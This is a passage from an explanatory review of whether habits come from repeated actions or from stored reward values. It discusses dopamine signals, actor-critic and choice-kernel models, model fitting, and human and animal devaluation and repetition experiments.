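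The results do not favour repetition either. In the first experiment, a person's tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward did not predict their sensitivity to devaluation. In the second, people who repeated their choices more were more sensitive to devaluation, the opposite of what one would expect if repetition caused their habits. In both experiments, people with weaker planning persisted more, which both theories predict.

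### Overlapping signals in the brain

Brain imaging also casts doubt on the idea that model-free learning produces habits. If it did, its signals should appear mainly in the brain regions that habits need. According to Miller and colleagues, studies of people doing tasks like Gillan's have tended to find model-free and model-based signals in overlapping regions, including parts of the frontal lobe and the ventral and dorsomedial striatum. Goal-directed behaviour depends on most of these regions. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that two studies, Wunderlich, Dayan and Dolan (2012) and Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), point the other way.

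The overlap suggests that cached values contribute to goal-directed choice. In 2005, Daw and colleagues had already suggested the same mixture of planning and cached values that Okitsu and Sakai's simulated rat uses. The overlap is weaker evidence about habits, because people in these studies usually practise for an hour or so and may not have formed habits for the scanner to detect.

Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others, no longer seems to settle whether habits are stored reward values. Dopamine neurons fire when an animal receives an unexpected reward, and after learning they fire at the signal that predicts the reward, which is how a model-free reward prediction error should behave. But Miller and colleagues list findings that link dopamine to planning. Drugs that raise dopamine increase people's use of model-based learning. People with Parkinson's disease, who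 have lost many dopamine neurons, use it less, and medication restores it.

Dopamine also responds to prediction errors unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats learning that one neutral cue predicts another, before either cue had been paired with reward. In both the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, dopamine tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later errors in predicting reward. So finding dopamine in a circuit doesn't show that the circuit stores reward values.

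### Learners that fall between the two theories

Reward can build a habit without being stored in it. An actor-critic learner, a standard design in reinforcement learning, has two parts. The critic estimates how much reward a situation brings, V, and the actor holds a preference p for each action. In the simplest case, where a reward R follows at once, both parts learn from the same reward prediction error:

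δ = R − V

V_new = V + α_V × δ

p_new = p + α_p × δ

The agent puts the preferences, and no values, into the softmax when it chooses.

A preference is different from a prediction of reward. Suppose that one rat is new to a box, so V is 0, and another has had so many free pellets there that V is already 1. Each presses the lever 20 times and gets a pellet every time, with both learning rates at 0.1. The new rat's preference for pressing rises to 0.88, but the other rat's stays at 0 because it already expected every pellet. A cached value or a habit strength for pressing would have reached 0.88 in both rats.

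An actor's preferences pass the devaluation test for a habit as easily as cached values do, because they don't change while the lever is out of reach. This answers much of Miller and colleagues' objection. Such a preference resembles the link in Thorndike's law of effect, which reward strengthens without becoming part of it. In the repetition model, however, an unrewarded press strengthens the habit, whereas it weakens an actor's preference if the agent expected a reward. Devaluation tests cannot detect this difference, so researchers have looked for it in other data, such as long records of people's choices.

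Other learning methods also blur the line between model-free learning and planning. Miller and colleagues describe one in which an agent stores, for each state, the states it expects to visit later. Suppose a rat has stored that pressing a lever leads to grain 80% of the time. If grain is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.8, and if grain becomes worth 0, pressing is worth 0 as soon as the rat multiplies the two numbers. The rat therefore passes the test for goal-directed control without searching through the consequences of its actions. But if the experimenter rewires the lever to deliver sugar, and the rat learns this without pressing it, the rat's stored prediction will still be grain, which is now wrong.

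A rat that adjusts to devaluation must have some record of which outcome its action produces, but it is not necessarily planning. A rat that fails to adjust might be using cached values, preferences or habit strengths.

### Which part of the brain do habits need?

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine reported in 2004 that damage to the dorsolateral striatum prevented habits from forming. Daw and colleagues report that rats with this damage, or with a loss of the dopamine supply to the region, learned to press a lever fairly normally, but even after overtraining they pressed less once the food lost its value. By contrast, damage to the dorsomedial striatum or the prelimbic cortex made even moderately trained rats insensitive to this loss of value.

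This is strong evidence for two systems that can each take over from the other, but the habit system could be in the dorsolateral striatum under either theory. The loss of dopamine is more informative because it suggests that habits need a dopamine signal to form. That fitted the cached-value theory, in which the signal is a reward prediction error. It was a problem for the repetition view because, in its basic form, strengthening by use does not require dopamine.

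Bogacz's DopAct model, set out in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, gives dopamine a role in the repetition view. In this model, the dopamine neurons that supply the goal-directed system signal reward prediction errors, while those that supply the habit system, which Bogacz places in a circuit through the dorsolateral striatum, signal action prediction errors. Early in training the habit system predicts nothing, so every press produces a large action prediction error. The error shrinks as the habit system learns to copy the goal-directed system.

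Reward prediction errors and action prediction errors both shrink with practice, so an experimenter could not tell from the decline alone which error a neuron signals. The experimenter can distinguish them by changing the reward or the cue. An unusually large reward should raise the reward prediction error without changing the action prediction error. A familiar action that follows an unfamiliar cue should raise the action prediction error.

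Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal of this kind in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Their mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and moved to a port on the left or right for water. Dopamine in the tail rose as a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. The rise shrank over training and was smaller when the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound, but did not change when the mouse got more or less water than usual. Releasing extra dopamine there at the moment of choice made mice choose that side more often as the session went on, while releasing it when the outcome arrived had no effect. But the signal could not teach the task by itself. A simulated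 learner that used only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right equally often, because it repeated the even mixture it had started with, much as Thorndike's arithmetic implies. Adding the signal to an actor-critic learner sped up learning once the simulated choices had become consistent.

Greenstreet and colleagues found that the decline in dopamine remained after they accounted for the speed and angle of each movement, so changes in speed or angle with practice did not fully explain it. Collingwood fitted five models to the recordings from each mouse. Two learned to predict actions, two learned to predict rewards, and one learned nothing, so its signal followed the intensity of the movement. Within each pair, one model predicted only the present moment and the other also predicted future ones. Collingwood concluded that action prediction errors described the recordings better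 than reward prediction errors did.

This is a second analysis of the same mice, not a replication. Reward prediction errors were also unlikely to explain dopamine well in a region where it barely responds to reward. A harder test would be whether dopamine dips when a practised animal withholds an action it usually takes, as her model predicts. Greenstreet and colleagues also found that threats raise dopamine in the same region, and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

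### Are these signals tied to devaluation?

The lesion experiments tie the dorsolateral striatum and its dopamine supply directly to devaluation, but they do not show what learning signal the dopamine carries. Greenstreet and colleagues identify the signal that dopamine carries in the tail of the striatum, but they did not test whether the mice would keep choosing once they no longer wanted the water. They link this signal to devaluation on theoretical grounds, since an association that forms without reference to outcomes should not change when an outcome loses its value.

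Their evidence that control shifts with practice is more direct. Switching off neurons in the tail had little effect on choices early in training, but a growing effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. In their simulation, this shift happens without an arbiter. The actor's preferences fade when reward prediction errors are small, so the associations built by repetition gradually take over, while the critic still stores each sound's value. A simulated expert should keep choosing the same port after devaluation, because little besides these associations still controls its choices.

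The studies also differ in location. Most work on devaluation concerns the dorsolateral striatum, whereas Greenstreet and colleagues studied the tail, which receives less reward-related dopamine. They suggest that action prediction errors may occur throughout the striatum, and cite two findings. Movement-related dopamine activity declines with practice in a lever-pressing task, and dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum varies with how predictable each small movement is from the one before, even without rewards. Neither finding involves devaluation. To test whether such signals could explain habits that survive devaluation, experimenters could record dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum throughout lever training, occasionally changing the size of the pellet, and then devalue the food. If the rats kept pressing, and their dopamine during training had followed how expected each press was but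 not how large the pellet was, a cached value would be a poor explanation of their habit.

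## How do researchers tell repetition from reward in records of choices?

An unrewarded choice lowers the action's value but strengthens the habit of choosing it, so researchers can look for repetition in a long record of choices by examining what people do after unrewarded ones.

Researchers fit models to the choices. A model gives a probability to each choice the person made, and the product of those probabilities is the model's likelihood. A computer searches for the parameter values that maximise the likelihood. Extra parameters improve the fit even when they describe nothing real, so researchers penalise them. One common measure, for which lower values are better, is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood.

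### One past choice or many

The simplest repetition term is a bonus for whatever the person chose last, which modellers call stickiness. For two options A and B with values Q,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B) − κ × s))

where s is 1 if the last choice was A and −1 if it was B. A positive κ makes the person repeat the last choice, and a negative κ makes them switch.

Hoxha and colleagues gave their evolving agents a choice kernel, which replaces s with C_A − C_B, the difference between two records of past choices. The records have their own learning rate, and a weight φ replaces κ. When that learning rate is 1, the kernel reduces to the one-step bonus.

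The one-step bonus and the kernel can favour different options. If someone chooses A ten times and then B once, the one-step bonus favours B. A kernel that started at 0.5 for each option, with a learning rate of 0.1, still favours A, with values of 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B.

Human choices depend on more than the last trial. Brands, Knauth and colleagues (2026), in *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, predicted each choice from the four before it, citing Lau and Glimcher's 2005 study of monkeys as a precedent. All four mattered, even when the analysis also included past rewards.

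### Fitting eight choices by hand

Suppose a person chooses A four times and then B four times, and only the first choice is rewarded. The table shows the probability that three models give to each choice. The first is a plain value learner, the second adds a choice kernel, and the third is a value learner that learns from wins but ignores losses. All values and choice records start at 0.5, every learning rate is 0.5 except the third model's rate for losses, which is 0, β is 5, and φ is 3.

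| Trial | Choice | Reward | Value learner | Value learner with kernel | Value learner that ignores losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | A | 0 | 78% | 94% | 78% |
| 3 | A | 0 | 35% | 84% | 78% |
| 4 | A | 0 | 17% | 74% | 78% |
| 5 | B | 0 | 88% | 31% | 22% |
| 6 | B | 0 | 69% | 71% | 22% |
| 7 | B | 0 | 54% | 85% | 22% |
| 8 | B | 0 | 46% | 89% | 22% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives likelihoods of 0.0035 for the value learner, 0.049 with the kernel and 0.0006 for the learner that ignores losses. Guessing at 50% would give 0.0039. Setting β to about 2, the best value for the value learner, raises its likelihood only to 0.0047. If only the weights β and φ count as parameters, its AIC is then 12.7, against 10.0 for the model with the kernel. The kernel therefore improves the fit enough to justify its extra parameter, mainly because the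 model with it assigns higher probability to the person staying with A on trials 3 and 4. That model does worse than the value learner on trial 5, when the person switched.

Eight choices are too few to estimate the weights, however. If β and φ are in a ratio of 5 to 2, the model favours the option actually chosen on every trial after the first, so raising both weights together always improves the fit. Real records usually contain a hundred or more choices, and enough of them go against the model's predictions to prevent this.

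### Good news, bad news and false biases

On trials 2 to 4 alone, the learner that ignores losses fits almost as well as the kernel. It gives those three choices a joint probability of 47%, compared with 58% with the kernel and 5% for the plain value learner. If the record had ended there, a researcher who never tried a kernel might have concluded that this person learns from good outcomes and ignores bad ones.

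Many researchers have reported that people learn faster from wins than from losses. Kentaro Katahira argued in 2018 that some of these reports might be artefacts, because a model with no repetition term can account for repeated choices only through its learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed with simulated choosers that this can happen. Some of the choosers learned equally from wins and losses but tended to repeat their choices. Fitting a model without a repetition term to their choices gave the false result that they learned faster from wins.

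Researchers can also mistake unequal learning rates for a tendency to repeat or alternate. When simulated choosers learned faster from wins than from losses and had no tendency to repeat, fitting a model with a kernel and a single learning rate wrongly indicated perseveration. When they learned faster from losses, the same model wrongly indicated a tendency to alternate. A hybrid model with a kernel and two learning rates gave the correct result in both cases.

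Sugawara and Katahira then fitted the models to the choices of people picking between two options online. In one version of the task, 143 people saw only the outcome of the option they chose. Under a model with two learning rates and no repetition term, they appeared to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Adding a one-step bonus shrank this difference, and adding a kernel removed it. In the other version, 143 people also saw the outcome of the unchosen option. They appeared to learn more from outcomes that confirmed their choice, and this bias also disappeared only with the kernel. A one-step bonus can therefore be a poor control, because the repetition it misses still affects the estimated learning rates.

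People may still learn unequally from good and bad news. Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed two published datasets in which earlier researchers had found unequal learning, and the inequality remained in one of them. Hoxha and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nine datasets that found evidence for both unequal learning and a tendency to repeat past choices.

### Records that separate the two

The last three trials of the hand-fitted record separate the explanations much better than the first four. Option B has never been rewarded, so its value has never risen. In a model that ignores losses, A's value is still 0.75 and B's is still 0.5, so the model predicts that the person will go back to A. Only the kernel predicts a growing tendency to stay with B.

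A useful task lets people repeat choices that have never been worth making. This is hard to arrange with two options, because avoiding the bad one means repeating the good one. If only one of three options is good, a person who makes a mistake can either repeat an earlier mistake or make a new one.

Showing people more outcomes does not necessarily help researchers tell repetition from reward. Sugawara and Katahira simulated choosers who tended to repeat their choices, favoured confirming outcomes, and saw the outcomes of both options. This was the only simulated case in which model comparison failed to identify the model that had generated the data. Before collecting data, researchers can run the same check on any task by simulating people with known learning rules and testing whether the analysis recovers those rules.

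Researchers also need to know what the person is repeating. Suppose a task offers pictures of a cat and a dog that swap sides at random. If the cat moves to the right, someone who has just chosen it on the left might press the left key again, which repeats a movement, or press the right key, which repeats the choice of an object. If the cat always appeared on the left, researchers could not tell from the choices which of the two the person was repeating.

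When each picture calls for a particular key, a person may repeat the key they pressed on the previous trial, whichever picture is showing, or the key they pressed the last time the same picture appeared. Only the tendency linked to the picture fits the definition of a habit as an action that a situation triggers.

### Do people repeat their mistakes?

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, used a task of this kind to challenge the idea that people learn from reward by slowly updating values. She analysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. Each picture had one correct key out of three, which people learned by trial and error. In six of the datasets, the feedback was always truthful. A block contained two to six pictures, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times.

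People learned almost perfectly with two pictures and more gradually with six. Earlier models explained this with two components. One is working memory, the small store of information that a person can actively hold in mind. It records the latest outcome in full but fades quickly, and its share of control is

ρ × min(1, K/n)

where n is the number of pictures, K is the memory's capacity and ρ is its maximum share. If K is 3 and ρ is 0.9, memory has 90% of the control with two or three pictures and 45% with six. The other component was a slow value learner with no such limit.

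Collins tested this account by looking only at errors. Each picture had two wrong keys, so for each error she counted how often the person had already pressed that key for that picture and how often they had pressed the other wrong one. Someone who learns from failure should favour the wrong key they have tried less. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that had blocks of that size. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, and people tended to repeat their earlier errors.

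None of the models that combined working memory with value learning reproduced this pattern. Even making the slow component ignore errors was not enough, because working memory still steered people away from past errors in large blocks. To counter this, Collins let the slow component treat an error as if it were worth r₀, an amount between 0 (a failure) and 1 (a success). The best model set r₀ to 1.

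At that setting, the slow component becomes a repetition learner with a separate record for each picture, so even a wrong key press makes the person more likely to press that key again for the same picture. Unlike the repetition learner described earlier, Collins's version leaves the other keys unchanged. A model combining working memory with this component fitted best in all six datasets with truthful feedback and in the seventh, where 34 people received misleading feedback on some trials.

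Collins ruled out several other sources of repeated errors. All her models included a stickiness term for the tendency to press the same key on consecutive trials, which improved the fit but did not explain the errors. A constant preference for particular keys did not explain them either, nor did the policy compression described earlier, which favours keys that are useful for many pictures.

In simulations with two options, the repetition component alone did no better than chance. When a simple memory for the latest outcomes had half the control, the memory led to more choices of the better option, the repetition component strengthened that choice, and its preferences came to resemble those of a value learner. Working memory here plays the role that Miller and colleagues give to the goal-directed system, which is the same remedy for Thorndike's arithmetic. This result also explains how researchers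 could mistake repetition for value learning in two-option tasks.

### How far does this finding reach?

In Collins's account, working memory still learns from reward. Collins acknowledges that, in the version with misleading feedback, the memory component is a value learner that forgets. Her evidence therefore counts against a slow, unlimited store of reward values, but not against all learning from reward.

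Outcomes can also affect the slow component. The winning model for truthful feedback includes a parameter that can reduce learning in both components after errors. If this parameter is below 1, a wrong press still strengthens the habit, but by less than a correct one. Under Thorndike's law of exercise, both presses would strengthen it equally.

Collins considers whether truthful feedback might discourage people from using value learning, since one correct answer is enough to identify the right response. She thinks this unlikely, partly because the result held with misleading feedback, though that evidence comes from one small group. She also fitted a model that combined working memory, value learning and repetition. It did worse than the model without value learning but could reproduce the errors, so she doesn't rule out a contribution from value learning in other tasks. Participants made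 only a dozen or so presses per picture, far less training than an overtrained rat gets, and took no devaluation test afterwards, so Collins's term "habit-like" is safer for the slow component than "habit".

### Payoffs that drift

Most researchers who fit a kernel use it to account for repetition while they study something else. Brands and colleagues studied how tyrosine, a dietary supplement from which the body makes dopamine, affects choice. Each of 63 people took it on one day and a placebo on another, then made 300 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted over time.

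Their planned model had a one-step bonus for the last choice. In an unplanned analysis, they replaced this bonus with a kernel, which they call a habit vector, taken from the work of Miller and colleagues. The kernel predicted choices better on both days. Measured by how well the models predicted choices left out of the fit, the gain was 169 (standard error 36) after placebo and 102 (standard error 20) after tyrosine.

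Changing this one term also changed the conclusions about the tyrosine supplement. With the one-step bonus, tyrosine seemed not to affect repetition or exploration (choosing an option to find out what reward it now gives). With the kernel, it appeared to reduce both. The new estimates are fragile, since the 95% interval for repetition ran from −3.64 to −0.02 points, and the one for exploration just reached zero. The only result that held in both models was that people followed the values slightly more closely after tyrosine.

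A likely reason for the change is that exploration leads people to options they have neglected, which is the opposite of repetition's effect. If a model underestimates how far the influence of past choices extends, its estimate of exploration can also be wrong.

### Posting and toothbrushing

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't control which actions are rewarded. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, studied the posts of 2,696 users of Twitter, now X, and treated likes as the reward. Their models predicted how long a user would wait before posting again. In the reward-learning models, users waited less when they had recently received more likes, while in the habit model, users kept to their recent average wait regardless of the response to their posts.

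Turner and colleagues compared seven models, and hybrids of reward learning and habit did best, both in a first sample and in a second one with an analysis plan fixed in advance. They also tested a prediction of reward learning, that users should post again sooner after a post gets more likes than expected. Real users did, and so did simulated users who learned from reward, but simulated users with habits alone did not, so repetition alone cannot explain the posts.

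The winning hybrid did not fully reproduce the effect of unexpected likes, though. The effect was about −0.031 in the data, −0.011 in simulations of the hybrid and −0.050 in those of the simplest reward-learning model. The hybrid therefore seems to understate reward learning, which may mean that it wrongly attributes some of that learning to its habit component.

People who posted more often gave more weight to habit, and their waiting times depended on a longer stretch of past behaviour, though both relationships were weak or moderate. A steady posting rhythm may have causes other than habit, such as a job that involves posting or a daily commute. The model also assumes that likes do not depend on how long a user waits, which Turner and colleagues consider unlikely.

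Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, asked a more practical question: does a computed habit strength predict what people will do tomorrow? They attached motion sensors to the toothbrushes of 40 people in one study and 79 in another, and encouraged them to brush twice a day. Each day the model updated habit strength H by

H_new = H − d × H + g × (1 − H) × b

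where b is 1 if the person brushed as intended and 0 if not, g is the rate of gain and d the rate of decay. The full equation also has a term for the cue, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1 because people brush in the same bathroom at similar times.

The model's prediction score was the chance that it would assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen missed day than to a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 0.5.

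| Method of prediction | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly questionnaires | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Share of past days on which the person brushed as intended | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Computed habit strength and memory for the task | 0.74 | 0.82 |

These scores are for logistic regression, the most reliable of three prediction methods. Habit strength predicted clearly better than the questionnaires, which included people's own ratings of how automatic their brushing had become. It did slightly worse than a simple count of past days in the first study and slightly better in the second. When Zhang and colleagues set the model's parameters on one study and predicted the other, the simple count did better both times.

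The fitted rates suggest why the difference is so small. The best values were between 0.15 and 0.2 for decay and between 0.1 and 0.2 for gain. With both at 0.15, the habit strength of someone who never misses a day levels off at 0.5 and gets more than 90% of the way there within a week. Habit strength therefore mostly summarises the past week's brushing, and any advantage over the simple count may come from giving recent days more weight. The study did not test a model based on reward, so it cannot show whether people kept brushing out of habit or because they liked the result.

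### What a perseveration parameter can absorb

A positive weight on past choices does not necessarily measure habit. Past choices also reflect anything else that made the person choose as they did, so the weight will pick up any of those influences that the rest of the model leaves out.

Someone who prefers A and chooses it with 80% probability, independently on each trial, will repeat their previous choice about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model whose only term is a bonus κ for repeating the last choice would estimate κ at about 0.75 from these choices, even though no choice affects the next.

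Adding a constant preference for A fixes this case. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* does this, using separate terms for a bias towards certain actions and for the effect of past actions, and then tests unequal learning rates as another source of repetition. But a constant term cannot capture a preference that changes over time. Someone who prefers A for the first half of an hour and B for the second will still seem to be repeating past choices after the correction.

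Slow learning from reward is harder to rule out. Suppose option A was rewarded often for a hundred trials but has not been rewarded for the last ten. A person who remembers the whole period may sensibly keep choosing A for a while. If the fitted model has only one, fast-decaying reward memory, that memory will no longer reflect the good period, and the fit will wrongly attribute the person's continued choice of A to the kernel. This is a realistic worry, because Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question whether a few running estimates can summarise what people remember about past rewards. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, they replace parts of the usual models with small neural networks, so that the data can determine the form of those parts.

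These problems also affect comparisons of perseveration parameters between patients and healthy people, since the groups may differ in memory or in stable preferences. Better models can remove known confounds one at a time, but when people choose freely, whatever led them to choose an option often is likely to still influence their later choices. Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling how often a person takes each action.

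## Does repeating an action make people do it more when its reward is held constant?

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, controlled how often people chose a geometric shape by controlling which shapes appeared beside it. Volunteers had 800 milliseconds to choose one shape from each pair, and each of the eight shapes was always worth the same number of points, between 1 and 9. Suppose a pentagon and a circle were both worth 5. In each daily session, the pentagon appeared 30 times beside a 3-point shape and 10 times beside a 7-point shape. For the circle, these counts were reversed. Anyone trying to earn points would therefore choose the pentagon about 30 times a day and the circle about 10 times.

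Training lasted five days, with 160 choices a day. After every choice the experimenters showed the points for both shapes, so people learned as much about the circle as about the pentagon. In the final test, equally valuable shapes appeared side by side for the first time, and no points were shown. A value learner should have no preference between the pentagon and the circle, whereas a repetition learner should prefer the pentagon.

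The 213 people in the analysis tended to prefer the shapes they had chosen more often. Nebe and colleagues predicted each test choice from the difference in points and the difference in past choices, after putting both on a common scale. The weight was 0.222 for past choices and 2.258 for points. In an otherwise even choice, an advantage of one standard deviation in past choices raises the chance of choosing a shape to 56%, and the same advantage in points raises it to 91%.

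Practice had a relatively larger effect on speed. People responded about 2% faster for each standard deviation of past choices, nearly the same as the effect of points. They came to like shapes more when those shapes earned more points, but not when they had chosen them more often. We would expect this if repetition changes what people do without changing what they value.

People may instead have preferred the pentagon because it was usually the better shape on the screen, while the circle was usually the worse one. Over a session, the shapes shown with the pentagon were worth 4 points on average, and those shown with the circle were worth 6. A person who remembered the pentagon as the better option might prefer it however often they had chosen it. Nebe and colleagues point out that people cannot have relied only on such comparisons, because they also preferred shapes that were worth more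 in absolute terms. A mixture of relative and absolute value could still produce a small preference for the pentagon.

### Repetition without points

Nebe and colleagues' other new task avoided this problem because it had no points. The same volunteers saw pairs of abstract figures, and a blue frame showed which figure to choose within 500 milliseconds. In one pair, the frame marked the same figure on 80% of trials, and in the other it marked each figure equally often. After 600 trials with each pair over five days, the volunteers chose freely.

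Participants favoured the figures they had chosen more often, but the effect was small. Its weight of 0.144 would raise the probability of choosing a figure from 50% to about 54%, and the evidence only just passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.039). Practice had no detectable effect on speed or liking. The frame also drew more attention to one figure than the other, so attention could account for some of the preference. Nebe and colleagues acknowledge that following the instructions may have been rewarding in itself.

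Models fitted to the choices from the points task gave contradictory results. In the planned comparison, a value learner without a choice kernel did better for 159 people, a value learner with a kernel did better for 18, and the evidence was unclear for 36. A version added afterwards, in which the weights on value and on the kernel had to sum to 10, did better for 211 of the 213 people.

These two results are hard to reconcile. The restricted version is a special case of the model with a kernel, so if both can use the same range of weights, the fuller model must fit at least as well. Its score could be worse only by the penalty for its one extra parameter, about 7 points for 936 choices on the measure used. Yet the restricted version beat the plain value learner by more than 10 points for nearly everyone, while the fuller model usually lost to the plain value learner. The two models may have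 had different limits on their weights, or the computer search may have missed the best values. The preference between equally valuable shapes is therefore better evidence for repetition than either model comparison.

### Repeated routes on a grid

Researchers can also weaken the link between repetition and reward by changing what the same action earns. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, asked 70 people to move a character across a grid of 25 squares, collecting or losing points on the way. Each trial allowed four moves in six seconds, and there were 36 possible routes. The aim was to finish as close as possible to a target:

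reward = 100 − 2 × (distance between the points collected and the target)

A route that collected 50 points earned a reward of 100 when the target was 50, but only 80 when it was 60. The target varied between trials and the layout of points changed after every 20 trials, so someone who kept to one route would have earned less.

Legler and colleagues highlighted a default route to make sure that people repeated at least one route. The default was always worth the same number of points on average, and in half of the blocks it also came with a 25% chance of a bonus. It was among the best routes on 44% of the 320 trials.

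Simple counts gave little sign that people fell into a routine. People took the default route on 53% of trials in the first half and 55% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also used fewer different routes over time, but those who narrowed their choices most tended to improve their rewards most, so they may simply have learned to find better routes.

A model that considered every route at once gave a clearer result. It used a simplified form of Schwöbel and colleagues' count-based prior, in which each use of a route makes the person more likely to take it again. Suppose someone has taken one route 50 times and another once, and the familiar route would now earn 60 while the other would earn 100. With typical settings for the influence of reward, a person with a strong repetition bias (a starting count of 1.1) would still choose the familiar route almost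 twice as often as the better one. With a weak bias (a starting count of 100), they would choose the better route almost nine times as often as the familiar one.

This model predicted choices better than one with a fixed preference for the default route and one that used expected reward alone. The three scored 69,943, 73,286 and 74,302 respectively, where lower is better, and the gap between the first two was nearly nine times its standard error. But the repetition model was best for only 27 of the 70 people. All three models did about equally well for the others, because those people had little or no repetition bias.

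Among the 27 people the model had picked out, use of the default route rose from 46% to 52%. This is weak confirmation, since the model selected them partly because their choices became more repetitive.

The model comparison also leaves out a plausible alternative, that some people may have had stable preferences for routes that were easier to see or type. A repetition term would absorb these preferences, as it does in simpler choice tasks. Legler and colleagues tested a fixed preference only for the default route. When they estimated the repetition bias separately for the default and for all other routes, the original estimate closely matched the estimate for the other routes (a correlation of 0.95). A fixed preference for the default therefore cannot explain most of the effect, but fixed preferences for other routes might.

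People with a stronger repetition bias earned less reward (a correlation of −0.69). They were also slower, although one might expect a habit to make them faster. Legler and colleagues suggest that these people may have been less motivated, and so worked more slowly and fell back on familiar routes. If so, the fitted bias depends on how much a person plans as well as on how strongly repetition affects them.

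### A sequence hidden in the key presses

In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), Wagner, Frölich and colleagues gave people far more practice and much less time to respond. Sixty people each completed 14 blocks of 480 trials over two days. On most trials, a target appeared in one of four positions and they had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which the participants were not told about. Each person would have gone through the sequence about 280 times in those seven blocks. In the other blocks, the order was random.

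Two of the positions gave a point 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and participants knew which were better. On 15% of trials, two targets appeared, one in a better position and one in a worse position, and participants could press either key. In the repeating blocks, one of the two was always the next step in the sequence, so habit conflicted with the goal of earning points only when that step was in the worse position.

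A key's reward did not depend on whether it came next in the sequence. A learner that stored one value per key would therefore choose the better target equally often whether or not it came next. The participants chose it most often when habit and goal agreed, less often in the random blocks, and least often when habit and goal conflicted. Compared with the random blocks, they were about 20 milliseconds faster when habit and goal agreed and about 3 milliseconds slower when they conflicted. They still chose the better target on 85% of all two-target trials, so the sequence influenced their choices but did not determine them.

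Wagner and colleagues modelled the habit strength of a key as the share of times a person had pressed it after the same two previous presses. For example, someone who had pressed S 90 of the 100 times after K and X would have a habit strength of 0.9 for S at that point. Models that included habit strength predicted choices better than models that used only reward values, even though the researchers had given the reward-only models the type of each trial.

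The study concludes that the habit strengthened with repetition. But the comparison is stronger evidence that past presses have an influence than that the habit grows gradually, because the measure is a share, not a running total. If only one key ever follows a given pair in the sequence, that key's share is 1 after one pass and still 1 after 280.

The task also can't fully separate repeating a movement from predicting a target. In the repeating blocks, the next key in the sequence was also the next position to light up. A person might have learned to expect a target on the left, and so noticed it sooner when two targets appeared, without forming a habit of pressing the left key.

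### Holding a habit back

Wagner and colleagues also asked whether people could reduce the influence of the sequence when it led to the worse target. They added a term to the model that weakens the habit when it conflicts with the learned values. Substantial evidence favoured the model with this term over the simpler one for 30 of the 60 people, while the evidence favoured the simpler one for 7. For the group as a whole, the difference between the models was within the margin of error.

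The people who seemed to restrain the habit were not younger, and they did not follow reward more closely in general. On the second day their choices depended less on the learned values than other people's did, so greater effort or ability does not explain their apparent restraint well.

A drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold, helped show when the habit acted. People started closer to the threshold for the better target when habit and goal agreed, and evidence for that target built up more slowly when they conflicted. Wagner and colleagues interpret this as people preparing the habitual response in advance when it is useful and inhibiting it during the trial when it is not. But the build-up would also slow if the habit pulled people towards the wrong key and they did not inhibit it.

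### Why has extra training so rarely made people habitual?

The experiments above tested whether repetition creates a preference. The older approach is to overtrain an action and then devalue its outcome. Adams found that overtrained rats kept performing the action after devaluation, but this has been difficult to reproduce in people.

Tricomi and colleagues reported the main success in 2009. They trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, then let each person eat one snack until full. People who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five later attempts to produce a similar effect, including two close replications.

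| Task | People | Practice compared | Did more practice produce more habitual behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No |
| Pressing pedals to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No reliable effect |
| Pressing keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | No |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | One day or three days | No |
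| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | One day or three days | No |

In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrode on one wrist, so pressing the pedal on that side was no longer useful. People cut their presses on that side by 74% and on the other side by 2%, whether they had trained briefly or at length. In the noise experiment, the people with the most training were if anything slightly more responsive to the change than those with a moderate amount. In the New York snack experiment, the three-day group had averaged about 8,600 presses and the one-day group about 1,900, yet both groups pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of.

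In the coin experiment and the New York snack experiment, the data were about four times as likely under a model in which practice made no difference to the effect of devaluation as under one in which it did. This is moderate evidence against an effect of practice. The evidence from the shock experiment was much weaker.

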